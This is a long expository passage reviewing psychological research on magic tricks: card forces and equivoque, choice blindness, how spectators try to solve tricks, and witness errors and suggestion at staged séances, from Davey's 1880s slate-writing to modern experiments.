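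Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, compared the force with an honest version, in which the experimenter put the other packet on top and gave people the card they had really cut to. Only two of the 30 people who got the forced card realised what had happened. The two groups felt similar amounts of control over which card they got, averaging 47 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Pailhès and Kuhn call this an illusory sense of control, but a rating of 47 is not very high, and people gave sensible reasons for it. They couldn't see the faces of the cards, and the experimenter had told them which one to take. Even in the honest version, they couldn't deliberately cut to a card they wanted. They were more clearly mistaken about cause and effect, because they thought that cutting elsewhere would have given them a different card.

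The mistake was hard to prevent. The force worked just as well without the pause or distraction that magicians consider important. When the researchers numbered the backs of the cards, so that people could see they were taking the original top card, only five of 30 realised it. In a simpler version, the experimenter skipped the cross and just pointed to the original top card after the cut. Fourteen of 30 saw through this. The other 16 typically said they had expected to get the card they cut to and had paid no attention to the numbers. Pailhès and Kuhn suggest that people replace the unfamiliar sequence with a familiar one, in which they cut the deck and take the card at the cut.

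*Equivoque*, or the "magician's choice", works by reinterpreting what the spectator does. Suppose the magician wants the spectator to end up with the third of four cards. She asks them to touch two cards. If the third card is one of them, she removes the other two. If it isn't, she removes the two they touched. She then asks them to touch one of the remaining two cards. If they touch the third card, she removes the other one, and if they touch the other one, she removes that, so the third card is always left. The magician says "touch" instead of "choose" because "touch" doesn't commit her to keeping or discarding anything.

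In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn performed this technique on 97 people, and none of them understood how it worked. Nearly half had seen the experimenter keep what they touched in one round and discard it in the other, but they felt just as much influence over the outcome as everyone else. Another 50 people went through the procedure three times in a row, and none worked it out either. Their sense of influence stayed about the same, although they felt less free each time.

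In a third experiment, people touched slips of paper bearing the names of four holiday destinations and always ended up with Paris. The experimenter used equivoque on some of them and told the others at the start that they would get Paris. On average, people rated their influence over the outcome at 62 out of 100 after equivoque, and those told in advance still rated theirs at 44. Eleven of the 44 people in the second group had forgotten the announcement, and some of them were sure they had chosen Paris themselves. A middling rating on this scale is therefore poor evidence that someone believes they determined the outcome, but the difference between the groups suggests that equivoque misled people.

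People who went through equivoque were also more likely to agree that they had chosen the destination if the experimenter had treated their touches consistently (75 out of 100, compared with 45). The others may have partly noticed the inconsistency. But the consistent group also included everyone who had touched Paris in both rounds, who had good reason to feel they had chosen it.

### Choice blindness

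Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) let people choose freely and then used sleight of hand to give them what they had rejected. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one, and he secretly slid over the rejected woman's photograph instead.

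People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of these trials. The detection rate rises to about a quarter if it includes people who said later that something had seemed wrong. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Most people then explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman was wearing. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones they gave for faces they had really chosen.

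The earrings show that people can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice. This doesn't mean that people's explanations are usually wrong. Someone who believes they chose a face will look for what seems attractive about it. If nobody has switched the photograph, the feature they find may often be what attracted them.

Later experiments found choice blindness in decisions about money and in eyewitness identifications. In 2010, Hall and colleagues had supermarket shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly gave them the one they liked less to try again while they explained their preference. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In 2013, the group secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey. The voters noticed at most 22% of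 the altered answers, and 92% of the voters accepted the resulting overall score as their own.

Being given the wrong item may also change what people prefer. In a 2014 experiment that Pailhès and colleagues describe, people who had accepted a face they had originally rejected were more likely to choose it in a second round. Equivoque had no such effect. People who thought they had chosen Paris liked it no more than people who had been given it. Pailhès and colleagues had not asked people for reasons, so they suggest that justifying a choice may be what changes the preference.

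In an Argentine experiment by Andres Rieznik and colleagues (2017), people again accepted altered answers to political questions, but unlike in Sweden, their voting intentions did not change. They were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the change. Some information seems to have registered, as with the unreported shapes in the inattentional blindness experiments.

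People invent reasons for their choice less often when a magician forces a card on them. Pailhès and Kuhn write that most people in two of these studies invented reasons, but the published figures don't support this. Olson and colleagues asked 61 people why they had chosen their card in the live riffle force. Thirty-two said they had no reason, and 19 said it was the only card they saw clearly or that it stood out, which was essentially correct. Only ten invented a reason, and eight of them mentioned the card's bright colour, some even when the card was black.

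In the three of diamonds experiment, 28 of the 35 people who chose a three did not claim to know why. Of the seven who did, three mentioned the gestures. The other four said they had chosen at random or gave an unrelated reason, such as counting in threes or hating jewellery. There are many plausible reasons for choosing a photograph of a face but few for choosing a playing card, which may be why most people admitted that they didn't know.

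### Bias, awareness and free will

People often draw broad conclusions from experiments like these. Stone, who wrote a book about magic, claims in *Discover* magazine that we are "not nearly as free in our choices as we think we are". Goldsmiths, the university where Pailhès and Kuhn worked, publicised their research under the headline *Revealed: the magical secrets to tricking your free will*. Such claims combine the ideas that magicians can bias people's choices, that people don't notice, and that people therefore lack free will.

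The evidence for bias is strong, but it comes from choices that people had little reason to make one way or the other, such as which of four identical card backs to push. The holiday experiment involved something people do care about, but it used equivoque, an outcome force that gave them Paris whatever they touched, without making them want to go there.

There is also good evidence that people don't notice the influence, but what they miss depends on the technique. In the placement force, people don't know that a card's position affects their choice. In the priming force, 72% noticed at least some of the gestures, but hardly anyone connected them with the card they thought of. Some of Olson's spectators knew that they had seen only one card clearly, and most people still called the choice free. A high freedom rating can be correct, since a person asked to push a card could have pushed another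 one, and a person cutting a deck could have cut it somewhere else.

None of the experiments shows that people lack free will. Outcome forces control what happens after a decision, not the decision itself. Someone who presses a lift button that isn't connected to anything is wrong about what the button does, but presses it as freely as any other. Decision forces are more relevant because they influence the choice. But about half of the people in the placement experiments took a different card, and asking people to choose made the bias much weaker. Pailhès and Kuhn therefore propose treating free will as a matter of degree, where more deliberate choices are freer.

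Card tricks can't settle the philosophical question of whether that is a good account of free will. Someone who thinks a free choice must have no prior causes will see a preference for the third card as just another choice with a cause. If freedom instead means being able to act on good reasons, the important test would be whether a force still works when people have a reason to resist it. A researcher could repeat the placement force after telling people that the first card is worth ten pounds.

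## Experiments on why spectators fail to work out the method

When Pailhès and Kuhn numbered the backs of the cards in the criss-cross force, most people still didn't realise they were taking the original top card, although they had seen everything they needed to work it out. Many tricks leave spectators in a similar position. They know there is a method, have seen most of the evidence and want the answer, but can't find it. Psychologists have therefore started using tricks as puzzles, showing people films of them and asking how the magician did it.

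### Assumptions that nobody states

In one of these films, a magician pours water from a glass into a coffee mug, snaps his fingers and turns the mug over. A large ice cube falls out. Anyone who finds this impossible is making several assumptions, including that the mug was empty, that the water went into it, that the ice is real and that no water is left inside. Only the first is false. The mug already held the ice cube and a piece of white napkin glued to the bottom, and the napkin soaked up the water. The inside of the mug is also white, so the audience can't see the napkin when the magician casually shows them the mug as if it were empty.

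Other assumptions help with many tricks. Spectators tend to assume that the deck is ordinary, that the volunteer is a stranger and that the trick begins when the magician announces it. If every card is the seven of clubs, predicting the spectator's card is easy. A volunteer who works for the magician can "think of" whatever card they agreed on. A magician who peeked at a card while people were finding their seats has already done the difficult part when the audience starts watching.

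Smith, Dignum and Sonenberg (2016), in *The Construction of Impossibility*, used magicians' manuals to analyse how such assumptions work. They describe a trick as two parallel sequences of events, one that the spectator believes in and one that the magician knows is happening. The two often differ from the start, and once they do, honest actions deceive spectators too. The magician with the mug pours in real water, which helps to mislead the audience because they are already wrong about the mug.

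Magicians seldom put these assumptions into words. The magic writer Dariel Fitzkee advised that "implication is always stronger than a direct statement", and manuals warn against telling people that a prop is normal, because it makes them wonder. If a performer handles a deck like an ordinary one, spectators can conclude for themselves that it is ordinary. They then have no claim to doubt, which probably helps explain why they rarely list the assumption when they look for the method. Experience also works against them, because people who drink coffee every day have never needed to check a mug for a hidden napkin. The list of things that could be odd about a mug also has no obvious end.

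Spectators could still decide that they must have missed something. People do this all the time. Someone whose keys are not on their hook assumes they left them somewhere else, not that the keys moved by magic. Smith and colleagues ask why spectators don't dismiss a trick in the same way. Their answer is that the magician traps people between what they see now and what they expect from their memory of the events before it. For the ice cube, the conflict comes from four beliefs that can't all be true:

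1. The mug was empty at the start.
2. Only water went into it.
3. Water at room temperature doesn't freeze in a few seconds.
4. An ice cube came out.

To escape the contradiction, a spectator has to give up at least one of these four beliefs. But they remember the first two, know the third from long experience and can see the fourth, so none looks like a mistake and the trick seems impossible.

This analysis explains why magicians want audiences to follow most of what happens. The magician Darwin Ortiz warns that Three-Card Monte would fail if the performer moved the cards too fast for people to follow without concentrating. Spectators who lost track of the card would have an ordinary explanation for being wrong. Smith and colleagues based their account on logic and manuals, which can be wrong about why tricks work. Other researchers have tested whether false assumptions stop people from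 finding the method.

### Sudden solutions and gradual ones

Amory Danek and colleagues introduced tricks as a problem-solving task in *Working wonders?* (2014). They started from the theory that people's existing knowledge limits the solutions they consider, and that *insight* comes when people drop an unnecessary limit. In a classic example, people have to make four equal triangles from six matches. They fail as long as they lay the matches flat, but succeed once they think of building a pyramid.

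Fifty people watched silent films of 34 tricks, up to three times each. When they had a solution, they stopped the film, described the method and said whether the idea had come as a sudden "Aha!" or step by step. The researchers left two people who solved nothing out of the analysis. The others offered a solution for about half of the tricks, but hardly ever during the first showing. They reported an "Aha!" for 41% of their solutions, and about 77% of these were right, compared with 56% of the gradual ones. Scores on a standard test of abstract reasoning didn't predict how many tricks people solved, although better-educated people solved more.

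People were also more confident in their sudden solutions, but the instructions had described an "Aha!" as something one feels fairly sure about. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, removed that part of the description and showed 51 students 32 short tricks. Again, sudden solutions were right more often (57%, against 37% for other solutions), and the students were more confident in them.

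The difference therefore seems real, but it doesn't show that sudden thinking is the better way to solve a trick. Both comparisons combined easy and hard tricks, and spectators may well solve an easy trick both suddenly and correctly. Hedne and colleagues found that some tricks prompted sudden solutions much more often than others.

A sudden solution can also be wrong. In *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017), 70 students rated the strength of their "Aha!" for each solution from 0 to 100. The average rating was 67 for correct solutions and 52 for incorrect ones, but 37% of the incorrect solutions were rated above the average for correct ones. The "Aha!" was stronger when it felt pleasant, sudden and certain, whether or not the solution was right.

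Danek and Wiley had encouraged the students to offer an idea even if they were unsure. The students suggested a solution for about 73% of the tricks, compared with 49% in the 2014 experiment, but solved only 27%, compared with 32%. The two experiments involved different people and slightly different marking, but encouraging people to answer seems to have produced mainly wrong answers.

Spectators may find it especially hard to give up a wrong solution that came to them suddenly. In a study by Hedne and colleagues, students wrote down each solution and then chose between four possible methods, one of which was correct. When their own solution was wrong, they reported choosing the option most like it 63% of the time if the solution had come suddenly and 51% of the time if it had not.

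It is less clear whether people have to be stuck before they have an insight, as some versions of the theory hold. In *It's a kind of magic*, Danek, Fraps and colleagues (2014) asked participants in their first experiment to rate five aspects of their "Aha!" moments. Happiness had the highest average rating, 89 out of 100, and having been stuck had the lowest, 61. The researchers suggest that people may be stuck only in the first moments of astonishment, before they start looking for a solution.

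### What hints reveal

If a false assumption stops people from solving a trick, a hint that undermines it should help. In a second experiment for *Working wonders?*, 62 people watched twelve tricks. Some received verbal hints that were relevant to the method but did not give it away, and they solved more tricks than those who received no useful hint.

Danek and Flanagin (2019), in *Cognitive conflict and restructuring*, used pictures instead. One of their tricks was the multiplying ball described earlier, in which a hollow half shell hides a real ball. The unhelpful picture showed a rabbit with many offspring, which fits the false idea that one solid ball has become two. The helpful picture showed Russian dolls, which suggests that one object was inside the other. In pilot tests, people solved about twice as many tricks after helpful pictures as after unhelpful ones. In another experiment,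 people who saw no picture had solved these tricks only 2.9% of the time after one viewing.

People saw the same films whichever picture they were shown, so many of those shown an unhelpful picture lacked an idea they could have used. This is good evidence that people can fail to solve a trick without missing anything on the screen. It is weaker evidence that a false assumption was blocking them, because the Russian dolls would also help someone who had made no assumption about the ball and was just searching through many possible methods.

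Even someone who guesses from the dolls that the ball is hollow will still see a whole ball. To solve the trick, they have to trust that guess over what they seem to see.

### A wrong explanation in the way

Magicians can also protect a method by suggesting a different one. Cyril Thomas, André Didierjean and Gustav Kuhn tested this in 2018 with a card trick whose very simple secret was that all the cards were identical. Mentioning another, unlikely explanation just once kept most people from finding the real one. Even when the researchers asked for an alternative, 80% did not think of identical cards.

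If people had missed the secret only because they believed the false explanation, asking them for a different explanation should have helped most of them. The false explanation seems to have influenced which ideas came to mind. But it doesn't account for all of the 80% who failed to think of identical cards, because some of them would have failed anyway.

*Too perfect to be good?* connects such findings with a long-running argument among magicians about the Too Perfect Theory, which holds that some tricks work better with a slight flaw. Suppose a volunteer names any card and the magician produces it from a sealed envelope. The trick looks so perfect that people may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the volunteer was in on it. The magician Tommy Wonder thought the theory was wrong and harmful to magic. Dominic Twose thinks people guess such methods because the methods are obvious, not because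 the tricks are perfect. John Carney argues that the problem is the lack of any other explanation, so the performer should provide a plausible one. The 2018 experiment supports Carney's advice and suggests that the alternative may not have to be very plausible.

### Answering an easier question

In the *flushtration count*, spectators misunderstand something that happens openly. The magician turns over a small packet of cards to show the bottom card, turns the packet back and slides a card off the top. He does this several times. Spectators believe they have seen every card and that all of them look the same, but he has shown them the same bottom card each time.

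Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn also studied this trick in 2018. Most viewers fell for it, although they could see and follow the sequence. The researchers explained this as *attribute substitution*, in which people answer an easier question in place of a difficult one without noticing. To know whether the cards are all alike, a viewer must track which card the magician shows and which he removes. It is much easier to judge whether all the cards he showed looked the same, which they did. People in the criss-cross force seem to have made a similar mistake when they replaced an unfamiliar sequence with an ordinary cut.

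*Illusions of Imagery and Magical Experiences* suggests that attribute substitution may make other tricks hard to solve. In a puzzle with two linked pairs of handcuffed arms, people may unknowingly try to work out how to separate two closed rings. Closed rings can't be separated, so anyone who does this will conclude that the puzzle has no solution. The arms and cuffs have a gap around each wrist, so they don't form a closed ring.

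The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from the flushtration count, where viewers could follow the sequence but still drew the wrong conclusion. For the handcuffs and several other tricks, the explanation is only a suggestion. Once we know what someone got wrong, we can easily find a simpler question they might have answered instead.

### When the odds make no difference

Some reactions to magic look like bad reasoning but are not mistakes. Viewers of the filmed mind-reading trick described earlier were almost as impressed when the magician named a number chosen from four possibilities as when he named one chosen from ten thousand. Magicians surveyed separately failed to predict this result. A lucky guess is 2,500 times as likely in the first case, so viewers might seem to have ignored an obvious difference in probability.

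Kuhn and colleagues instead think that viewers never supposed chance was involved. Bayes' rule shows why that matters. Let *p* be the probability, before the magician answers, that he is only guessing. If he is guessing among *n* numbers, he will be right with probability 1/*n*. If he has a secret method, suppose that he will always be right. After a correct answer, the probability that he was guessing is

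(*p*/*n*) / (*p*/*n* + 1 − *p*).

The table shows the result for two illustrative starting beliefs.

| Belief beforehand that he is guessing | After a correct answer from 4 numbers | After a correct answer from 10,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.0002% |

How many numbers there were should matter a lot to someone who starts out unsure whether the magician is guessing, but hardly at all to someone already nearly certain that he has a method, because luck is then a negligible explanation however many there were. People who know they are watching a magician have good reason to be nearly certain, so the experiment is doubtful evidence that they reason badly about probability.

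However, viewers who were thinking carefully about methods might still have found the larger range more impressive, because a magician can prepare a different ending for each of four numbers but can hardly do so for ten thousand. The similar ratings could therefore mean that viewers were sure there was a method but gave little thought to what it might be. To find out, researchers would need to ask viewers what methods they had considered as well as how impressed they were.

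### What brain imaging adds

A few researchers have studied how the brain responds to magic tricks, mostly with functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Danek and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Parris and others compared films of magic tricks with films of other surprising events. The tricks produced specific activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. Parris's team took this as a sign that the brain was detecting a violation of cause and effect.

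Danek's group replicated some of these findings in a 2015 study with a larger set of tricks. They also scanned the magician who had performed the tricks. His brain activity differed clearly from ordinary viewers', as we would expect if the tricks broke no causal rules for him. But he had practised the tricks and knew what was coming, so familiarity could explain at least some of the difference.

These studies support the fairly modest conclusion that viewers register a conflict between what they see and what they know about causes, and that this is more than ordinary surprise. Even this conclusion depends on how well the comparison films matched the tricks in other ways. The same brain areas also take part in many other activities, so we can't infer what a viewer was thinking from their activity alone. Detecting a conflict also doesn't explain why people fail to find the method, since they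 would have to notice something was wrong before they could begin to solve the trick.

Danek and Flanagin came closer to studying the solution itself. They scanned the brains of 30 people who watched each of 20 tricks once, saw a helpful or unhelpful picture, and then tried to explain the method aloud. They compared brain activity for the two kinds of picture to look for signs of conflict. They also compared activity for correct and incorrect answers to look for signs that people had changed how they understood the trick. The second comparison found activity in areas spread widely across the brain, and two areas were active in both.

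Danek and Flanagin inferred that someone's understanding had changed whenever that person gave the right answer; they did not observe the change itself. People who gave the right answer may also have been more confident, more pleased or readier to speak, and any of these could affect the brain scan. *Magic and cognition* found only five studies that were mainly about the brain and describes their evidence as preliminary.

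### What people count as impossible

A trick conflicts with what people know about causes, but some conflicts seem worse than others. *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics* asked people how much effort various magic spells would take. People thought the hardest were conjuring an object out of nothing and making one cease to exist. Their judgments also took into account whether a spell levitated something by 1 foot or by 100 feet. The judgments were consistent across three studies, and people's exposure to fantasy stories made no difference. People apparently apply their everyday understanding of objects even to events they think could never happen.

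Kuhn, Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *A folk taxonomy of magic*, examined how people group magic tricks. They classified tricks by what seems to happen, such as an object vanishing, and separately by the apparent cause, such as a magic wand. They then asked people how similar different tricks were and used the answers to build a tree, with the most similar tricks on neighbouring branches. The tree confirmed several distinctions that magicians traditionally make, including the one between mental effects, such as mind reading, and physical ones.

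The study is good evidence that the distinction between mental and physical effects is not just a convention among magicians. It is less informative about where people draw the line between possible and impossible, because participants judged how similar the tricks were, not whether the events could happen. The researchers also chose the categories the tricks came from, so the tree can show how those categories relate, but not whether people would have come up with them on their own.

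If spectators sort tricks by their effects, this could also make methods harder to work out, because tricks that look alike can work in different ways. A spectator who has learned how one vanish works may confidently but wrongly explain the next one the same way.

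## Séances, claimed psychics and the people who investigated them

Most people in the experiments described so far knew they were watching tricks, but people at a séance may not know this or may not believe it. A *séance* is a meeting at which a *medium*, someone who claims to be in touch with spirits, tries to produce messages or other effects for a group of *sitters*. Séances were most popular in the Victorian period. Some scientists took them seriously, partly because honest and intelligent people kept describing events that no trick seemed to explain. One way to test how reliable such descriptions were was to perform tricks for sitters and compare their reports with what had happened.

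### Davey's slates

S. J. Davey, who did this in the 1880s, began as a believer. In June 1884 he visited the medium William Eglinton, who was known for *slate-writing*. Medium and sitter held a school slate, with a crumb of pencil on it, against the underside of a table, heard scratching, and took the slate out to find a message. Davey could explain the messages only as the work of spirits. That September, some friends wrote the word "Beware" as a hoax. Davey found it on a slate he was sure he had just examined, and took the first train to London to show the slate to another friend.

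Another companion told Davey he had seen Eglinton faking the sound of writing. Davey then bought some slate-writing secrets and practised them on acquaintances. Their descriptions of his tricks were as emphatic, and as wrong, as he now suspected his own descriptions of Eglinton's had been. In 1886 he began to collect written reports. Using the name David Clifford, he gave free sittings, urged people to take precautions against trickery, and left most of them to decide what they had seen. Once he had their reports, he told them it was conjuring. Richard Hodgson of the Society for Psychical Research attended several sittings and took notes, and he and Davey published the reports with corrections in 1887.

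One sitter, under the pseudonym Mrs Y, came with her husband and daughter in September 1886. She washed a hinged slate, locked it and put the key in her pocket. When she unlocked it, she found an essay on psychical research written on both inner sides, with quotations from a book her daughter had picked from the shelves. Mrs Y wrote that her hand or her daughter's had been on the slate without a second's break. Hodgson, who was in the room, noted that this was wrong. She also wrote that the key went into her own pocket but later came out of her daughter's.

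Davey also produced more dramatic effects. On 7 October 1886, six people searched his dining room and his pockets, sealed the door, turned out the gas and joined hands with him around the table. A musical box floated about and hit one of them on the head. A woman's head appeared in the air, followed by a bearded man in a turban who bowed, raised a book and left through the ceiling with a scraping noise. One sitter, Marianne Johnson, wrote that nobody let go of Davey's hands until the end. But John Rait, who was holding Davey's right hand, wrote that he let go once, when the musical box stopped and Davey lit the gas to wind it up.

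### What the sitters got wrong

Hodgson sorted the mistakes in such reports into four main kinds. The examples below come from the slate-writing sittings.

| Kind of error | What the sitter reported | What others noted |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Mr Legge and Davey took the slate out from under the table for the first time | It was the second time. After the first, Davey put the slate back alone and used the opportunity |
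| Substitution | Mr Legge chose a slate and laid it over some pieces of chalk | Davey did both |
| Change of order | Miss Symons saw that a locked slate was blank after Davey's chance to write on it | She had seen this before his chance |
| Invention | Mr Padshah saw the slate come out twice, with a different answer each time | Hodgson and another sitter remembered it coming out once, with both answers |

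Different kinds of error in a witness's account can make a trick seem impossible. Suppose an honest witness says that she examined a slate just before writing appeared on it. She may never have examined it, or may have glanced at one side and remembered a thorough inspection. She may have examined it ten minutes earlier. Or her account may be correct but omit that the medium picked up the slate afterwards, which she didn't think worth mentioning.

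Some of these errors came from not noticing something, but others were failures of memory. Mr Padshah was certain that Davey had had no chance to touch the locked slate. After Hodgson told him that the writing was a trick and that he had lost sight of the slate, Padshah recalled when. Two months later he had forgotten this and suggested a different moment, when he had in fact been carrying the slate himself. He had also hoped for a message containing his first name, Boorzu, which he believed nobody else in the room knew. Davey wrote "Books", and Padshah read it as his name.

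Hodgson saw a similar error in India, where a street performer was making coins jump about on the ground. An army officer took out his own coin and bent to put it with the others. The performer leaned forward, took it from the officer's fingers and put it down himself, which was essential to the trick. At dinner that evening the officer insisted that he had placed the coin himself, even after his wife suggested otherwise. Hodgson thought the officer had seen the performer's hand but remembered his own intention instead. That is plausible, but the officer may not have noticed the hand.

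Sitters' beliefs may have affected their reports. Mr Y knew from the start that Davey was a conjurer, his daughter found out just before she wrote her report, and Mrs Y learned it only after writing hers. Hodgson thought that Mrs Y exaggerated the last trick, in which pieces of chalk moved under a glass, and that Mr Y played it down. Three members of one family are too few to establish a general rule, but another sitter who knew it was conjuring, Mr Dodds, agreed that he had unconsciously made one result sound less impressive than it was.

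The corrections also have weaknesses. Nobody could film the sittings, so Hodgson relied on his notes and memory, and on what Davey told him. He and a sitter named Mr Russell disagreed about when Davey had turned over two slates, and Davey said that Russell was right. But Davey knew when he had written each message, so he could tell that a sitter who claimed to have watched a slate continuously was mistaken. Davey also published nearly all the reports he received, leaving out six, so he and Hodgson did not pick only the worst.

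Some people thought Davey could read minds as well. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, pointed to the sitters who chose the book that Davey needed. Hodgson's *Reply to Mr. Alfred Russel Wallace* (1893) attributes these choices to a force, a technique for steering a choice that seems free. Davey might tell a sitter not to take a book that anybody would take, touch a conspicuous one, and wave his hand towards a dull-looking book in a corner. Hodgson counted six successes in fourteen attempts. Davey's chalk also drew the cross that Mr Y had thought of, but Davey had overheard Miss Y whispering the word to her mother.

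### Later séances with better controls

*Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room* (Wiseman, Greening and Smith, 2003) describes several later experiments of this kind. In 1932 Theodore Besterman reported that sitters he questioned about a mock séance underestimated how many people had been in the room, failed to mention that the experimenter had left it, and described movements of objects that had stayed still. In 1995 Wiseman and two others used trickery to move a pair of maracas in the dark. One in five participants said afterwards that someone had examined the maracas beforehand, although nobody had and the trick depended on their not being examined.

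Fraudulent mediums often misled their sitters with suggestions, which Besterman had deliberately avoided doing. Wiseman and colleagues tested the effect of such suggestions. At a 1996 convention for people interested in strange phenomena, 152 people each attended one of eight séances in a blacked-out room. An actor asked them to use their minds to move a maraca, a ball and a handbell, which were coated in luminous paint and stood on a small table. A hidden assistant used a stick to roll the maraca off the table and lift the ball. The actor did not say that the handbell had moved. Finally, he asked everyone to concentrate on the table and said things like "the table's lifting up now". An infrared camera confirmed that the table and the handbell stayed still throughout.

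Two weeks later, 110 of these people returned a questionnaire. About 31% said the table had moved and 10% said the bell had. The actor's suggestion was only about the table, so it probably explains most of the difference, although the two objects also differed in size and position.

It is less clear that these people saw the table rise. The bell was still standing on it, so a rising table would have lifted the bell too, but at least a fifth of the participants said that the table had moved without saying that the bell had. Some may have taken "moved" to mean "moved by itself", but people who remembered the actor's words better than the scene would also be expected to answer this way. The participants answered the questionnaire two weeks later, so it could not show whether the mistake arose during the séance or afterwards.

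People who believed that paranormal events can happen at séances were more likely than disbelievers to say the table had moved. The evidence for this difference is borderline, because if belief had no effect, chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one experiment in twenty. Belief was not clearly related to reports that the bell had moved, which suggests that believers were not just readier to report movement of any kind.

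To test whether believers were generally more suggestible, Wiseman and colleagues held twelve more séances in 1999 and received questionnaires from 125 of the 198 people who attended. This time the actor said that a motionless bell was moving and that a moving slate was still. Believers were more susceptible than disbelievers to the suggestion about the bell, which fitted their beliefs, but not to the one about the slate. About a fifth of the participants thought the séances had included genuine paranormal events. Technical problems prevented filming this time, so there was no independent check that the bell stayed still.

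Nyman and Wiseman (1999) describe participants at such séances who also felt cold shivers, energy flowing around the circle or a presence near the table. Thirty per cent of believers reported such feelings, compared with 8% of disbelievers. A person sitting in the dark and waiting for spirits may well shiver, so these reports are not necessarily mistaken, but it would be a mistake to treat the shiver as evidence of a spirit.

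### The key that went on bending

Film makes it easier to study suggestion separately from the confusion of a dark room. In 2005 Wiseman and Emma Greening published two experiments in which people watched a film of a fake psychic who appeared to bend a key with his mind and then put it on a table, where it lay still in plain view. Some viewers heard him say that the key was still bending, and in one experiment about 40% of them reported that it was. Very few of the viewers who did not hear the suggestion reported this.

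In the second experiment, people who reported that the key went on bending were more confident in their testimony than other people, so a witness's confidence was a poor guide to what the key had done. They were also less likely to remember that the psychic had said it was bending. This looks like a mistake about the source of a memory, in which people remember an idea but forget that someone else gave it to them. People who really had an impression of movement may also have paid less attention to the psychic's words.

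Other witnesses can have a similar effect. Wilson and French (2014), in *Magic and memory*, showed people a film of the same kind and had a stooge posing as another participant say what he had seen. When the stooge said that the key had continued to bend, people reported this more often than when he denied it or when there was no stooge. The psychic's own suggestion also increased such reports. If people discuss a séance before writing about it, their accounts may therefore be far from independent.

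Researchers are still uncertain how far belief in the paranormal affects memory for tricks. Wiseman and Greening found no difference between believers' and disbelievers' reports about the key, but Wilson and French found that believers were more likely to say it had gone on bending. In 1995 Wiseman and Robert Morris showed people films of tricks presented as psychic feats, and believers tended to remember less of the information that mattered for working out the method. In a 1980 study by Jones and Russell, described by Wiseman and colleagues, people watched a staged demonstration of extra-sensory perception. Believers often remembered a failed demonstration as a success, while disbelievers tended to remember even a successful one correctly. These studies suggest that believers are somewhat more likely to misremember in favour of the paranormal, but the 2005 experiments show that suggestion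 can mislead disbelievers too.

Memories of tricks also change over longer periods. In a first study of how well people remember a magic show, Camí and colleagues found that memory for the tricks faded much as memories of other events do. Sometimes people describe a trick as more impressive as they forget its details. In the Indian rope trick, a rope is supposed to rise into the air and stay there while an assistant climbs it. Rensink and Kuhn think it very unlikely that anyone ever performed the trick as witnesses describe it, and they attribute the descriptions to false memories. Some of the witnesses may have seen an ordinary balancing act decades before they wrote about it.

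### What people believe after watching a trick

A spectator can remember a trick accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the performer. In a 1980 experiment, Victor Benassi, Barry Singer and Craig Reynolds had a magician perform apparently psychic feats for students. They introduced him to different groups as a psychic, someone who might be a magician, or a magician. According to *Conjuring cognition*, a review of attempts to teach people through magic, about a third of the students told he was a magician still decided he was psychic.

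The researchers concluded that strong believers tend to ignore evidence against their beliefs. Some students may also have thought the introduction was part of the experiment and decided to trust their own eyes. They had no reason to doubt the introduction, but they had probably never learned how a magician could do such things. People who hear a performer called a magician know that a method exists, but not what it is, and some students apparently found a psychic easier to imagine than an unknown trick.

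Calling a performer a psychic or a magician does have some influence on how people explain what they see. In 2015 Christine Mohr, Thomas Koutrakis and Kuhn had a magician perform for 91 students after a lecture. Students told he was a psychic were more likely to explain the performance by psychic powers, and less likely to explain it by conjuring, than those told he was a magician. Their explanations also depended on what they already believed, as in the séance experiments.

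A performance may also change more general beliefs. Rensink and Kuhn mention earlier work in which tricks presented as psychic demonstrations increased belief in psychic phenomena. Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Magic Performances*, examined this in three studies with a total of 261 people, measuring their beliefs before and after a show. They also measured *repetition avoidance*, a bias in which people trying to produce a random series of numbers usually repeat a number less often than chance would. Earlier research had linked this bias to paranormal belief. If a performance could change both, that would help to show which one leads to the other.

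Lesaffre, Mohr, Kuhn and others published a larger experiment in 2020. In front of a class of students, a performer appeared to contact the dead relative of a woman who was actually his accomplice. Of 419 students, 65% said they had seen a genuine paranormal event. Their belief in spirits increased, but their overall paranormal beliefs and their repetition avoidance stayed the same. A single show can evidently persuade most of a class that one event was real without making them more inclined to believe other paranormal claims, such as those about witches or lucky numbers. The students watched the show in a university classroom, where they probably did not expect a lecturer to arrange a fake séance.

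Magic tricks can also create false beliefs about psychology. Yuxuan Lan and colleagues (2018) had a magician appear to read a volunteer's thoughts in a classroom and claim to be using psychological skills. Afterwards, students believed more strongly that someone can read minds from tiny facial expressions and steer people's behaviour by subtle suggestion. The effect was the same whether the researchers had introduced the man as a magician or as a psychologist. False psychological explanations, which earlier caused trouble for researchers, apparently mislead ordinary audiences too. These students were perhaps more reasonable than those who believed in spirits, since psychologists do study facial expressions and priming, but they knew too little to tell which claims went beyond the real findings.

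### Uri Geller at the Stanford Research Institute

Trained investigators have also accepted performances that magicians considered tricks. Uri Geller, an Israeli performer, became famous in the early 1970s for bending spoons and apparently reading minds. Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, physicists at the Stanford Research Institute in California, tested him and published their results in *Nature* on 18 October 1974 as "Information transmission under conditions of sensory shielding".

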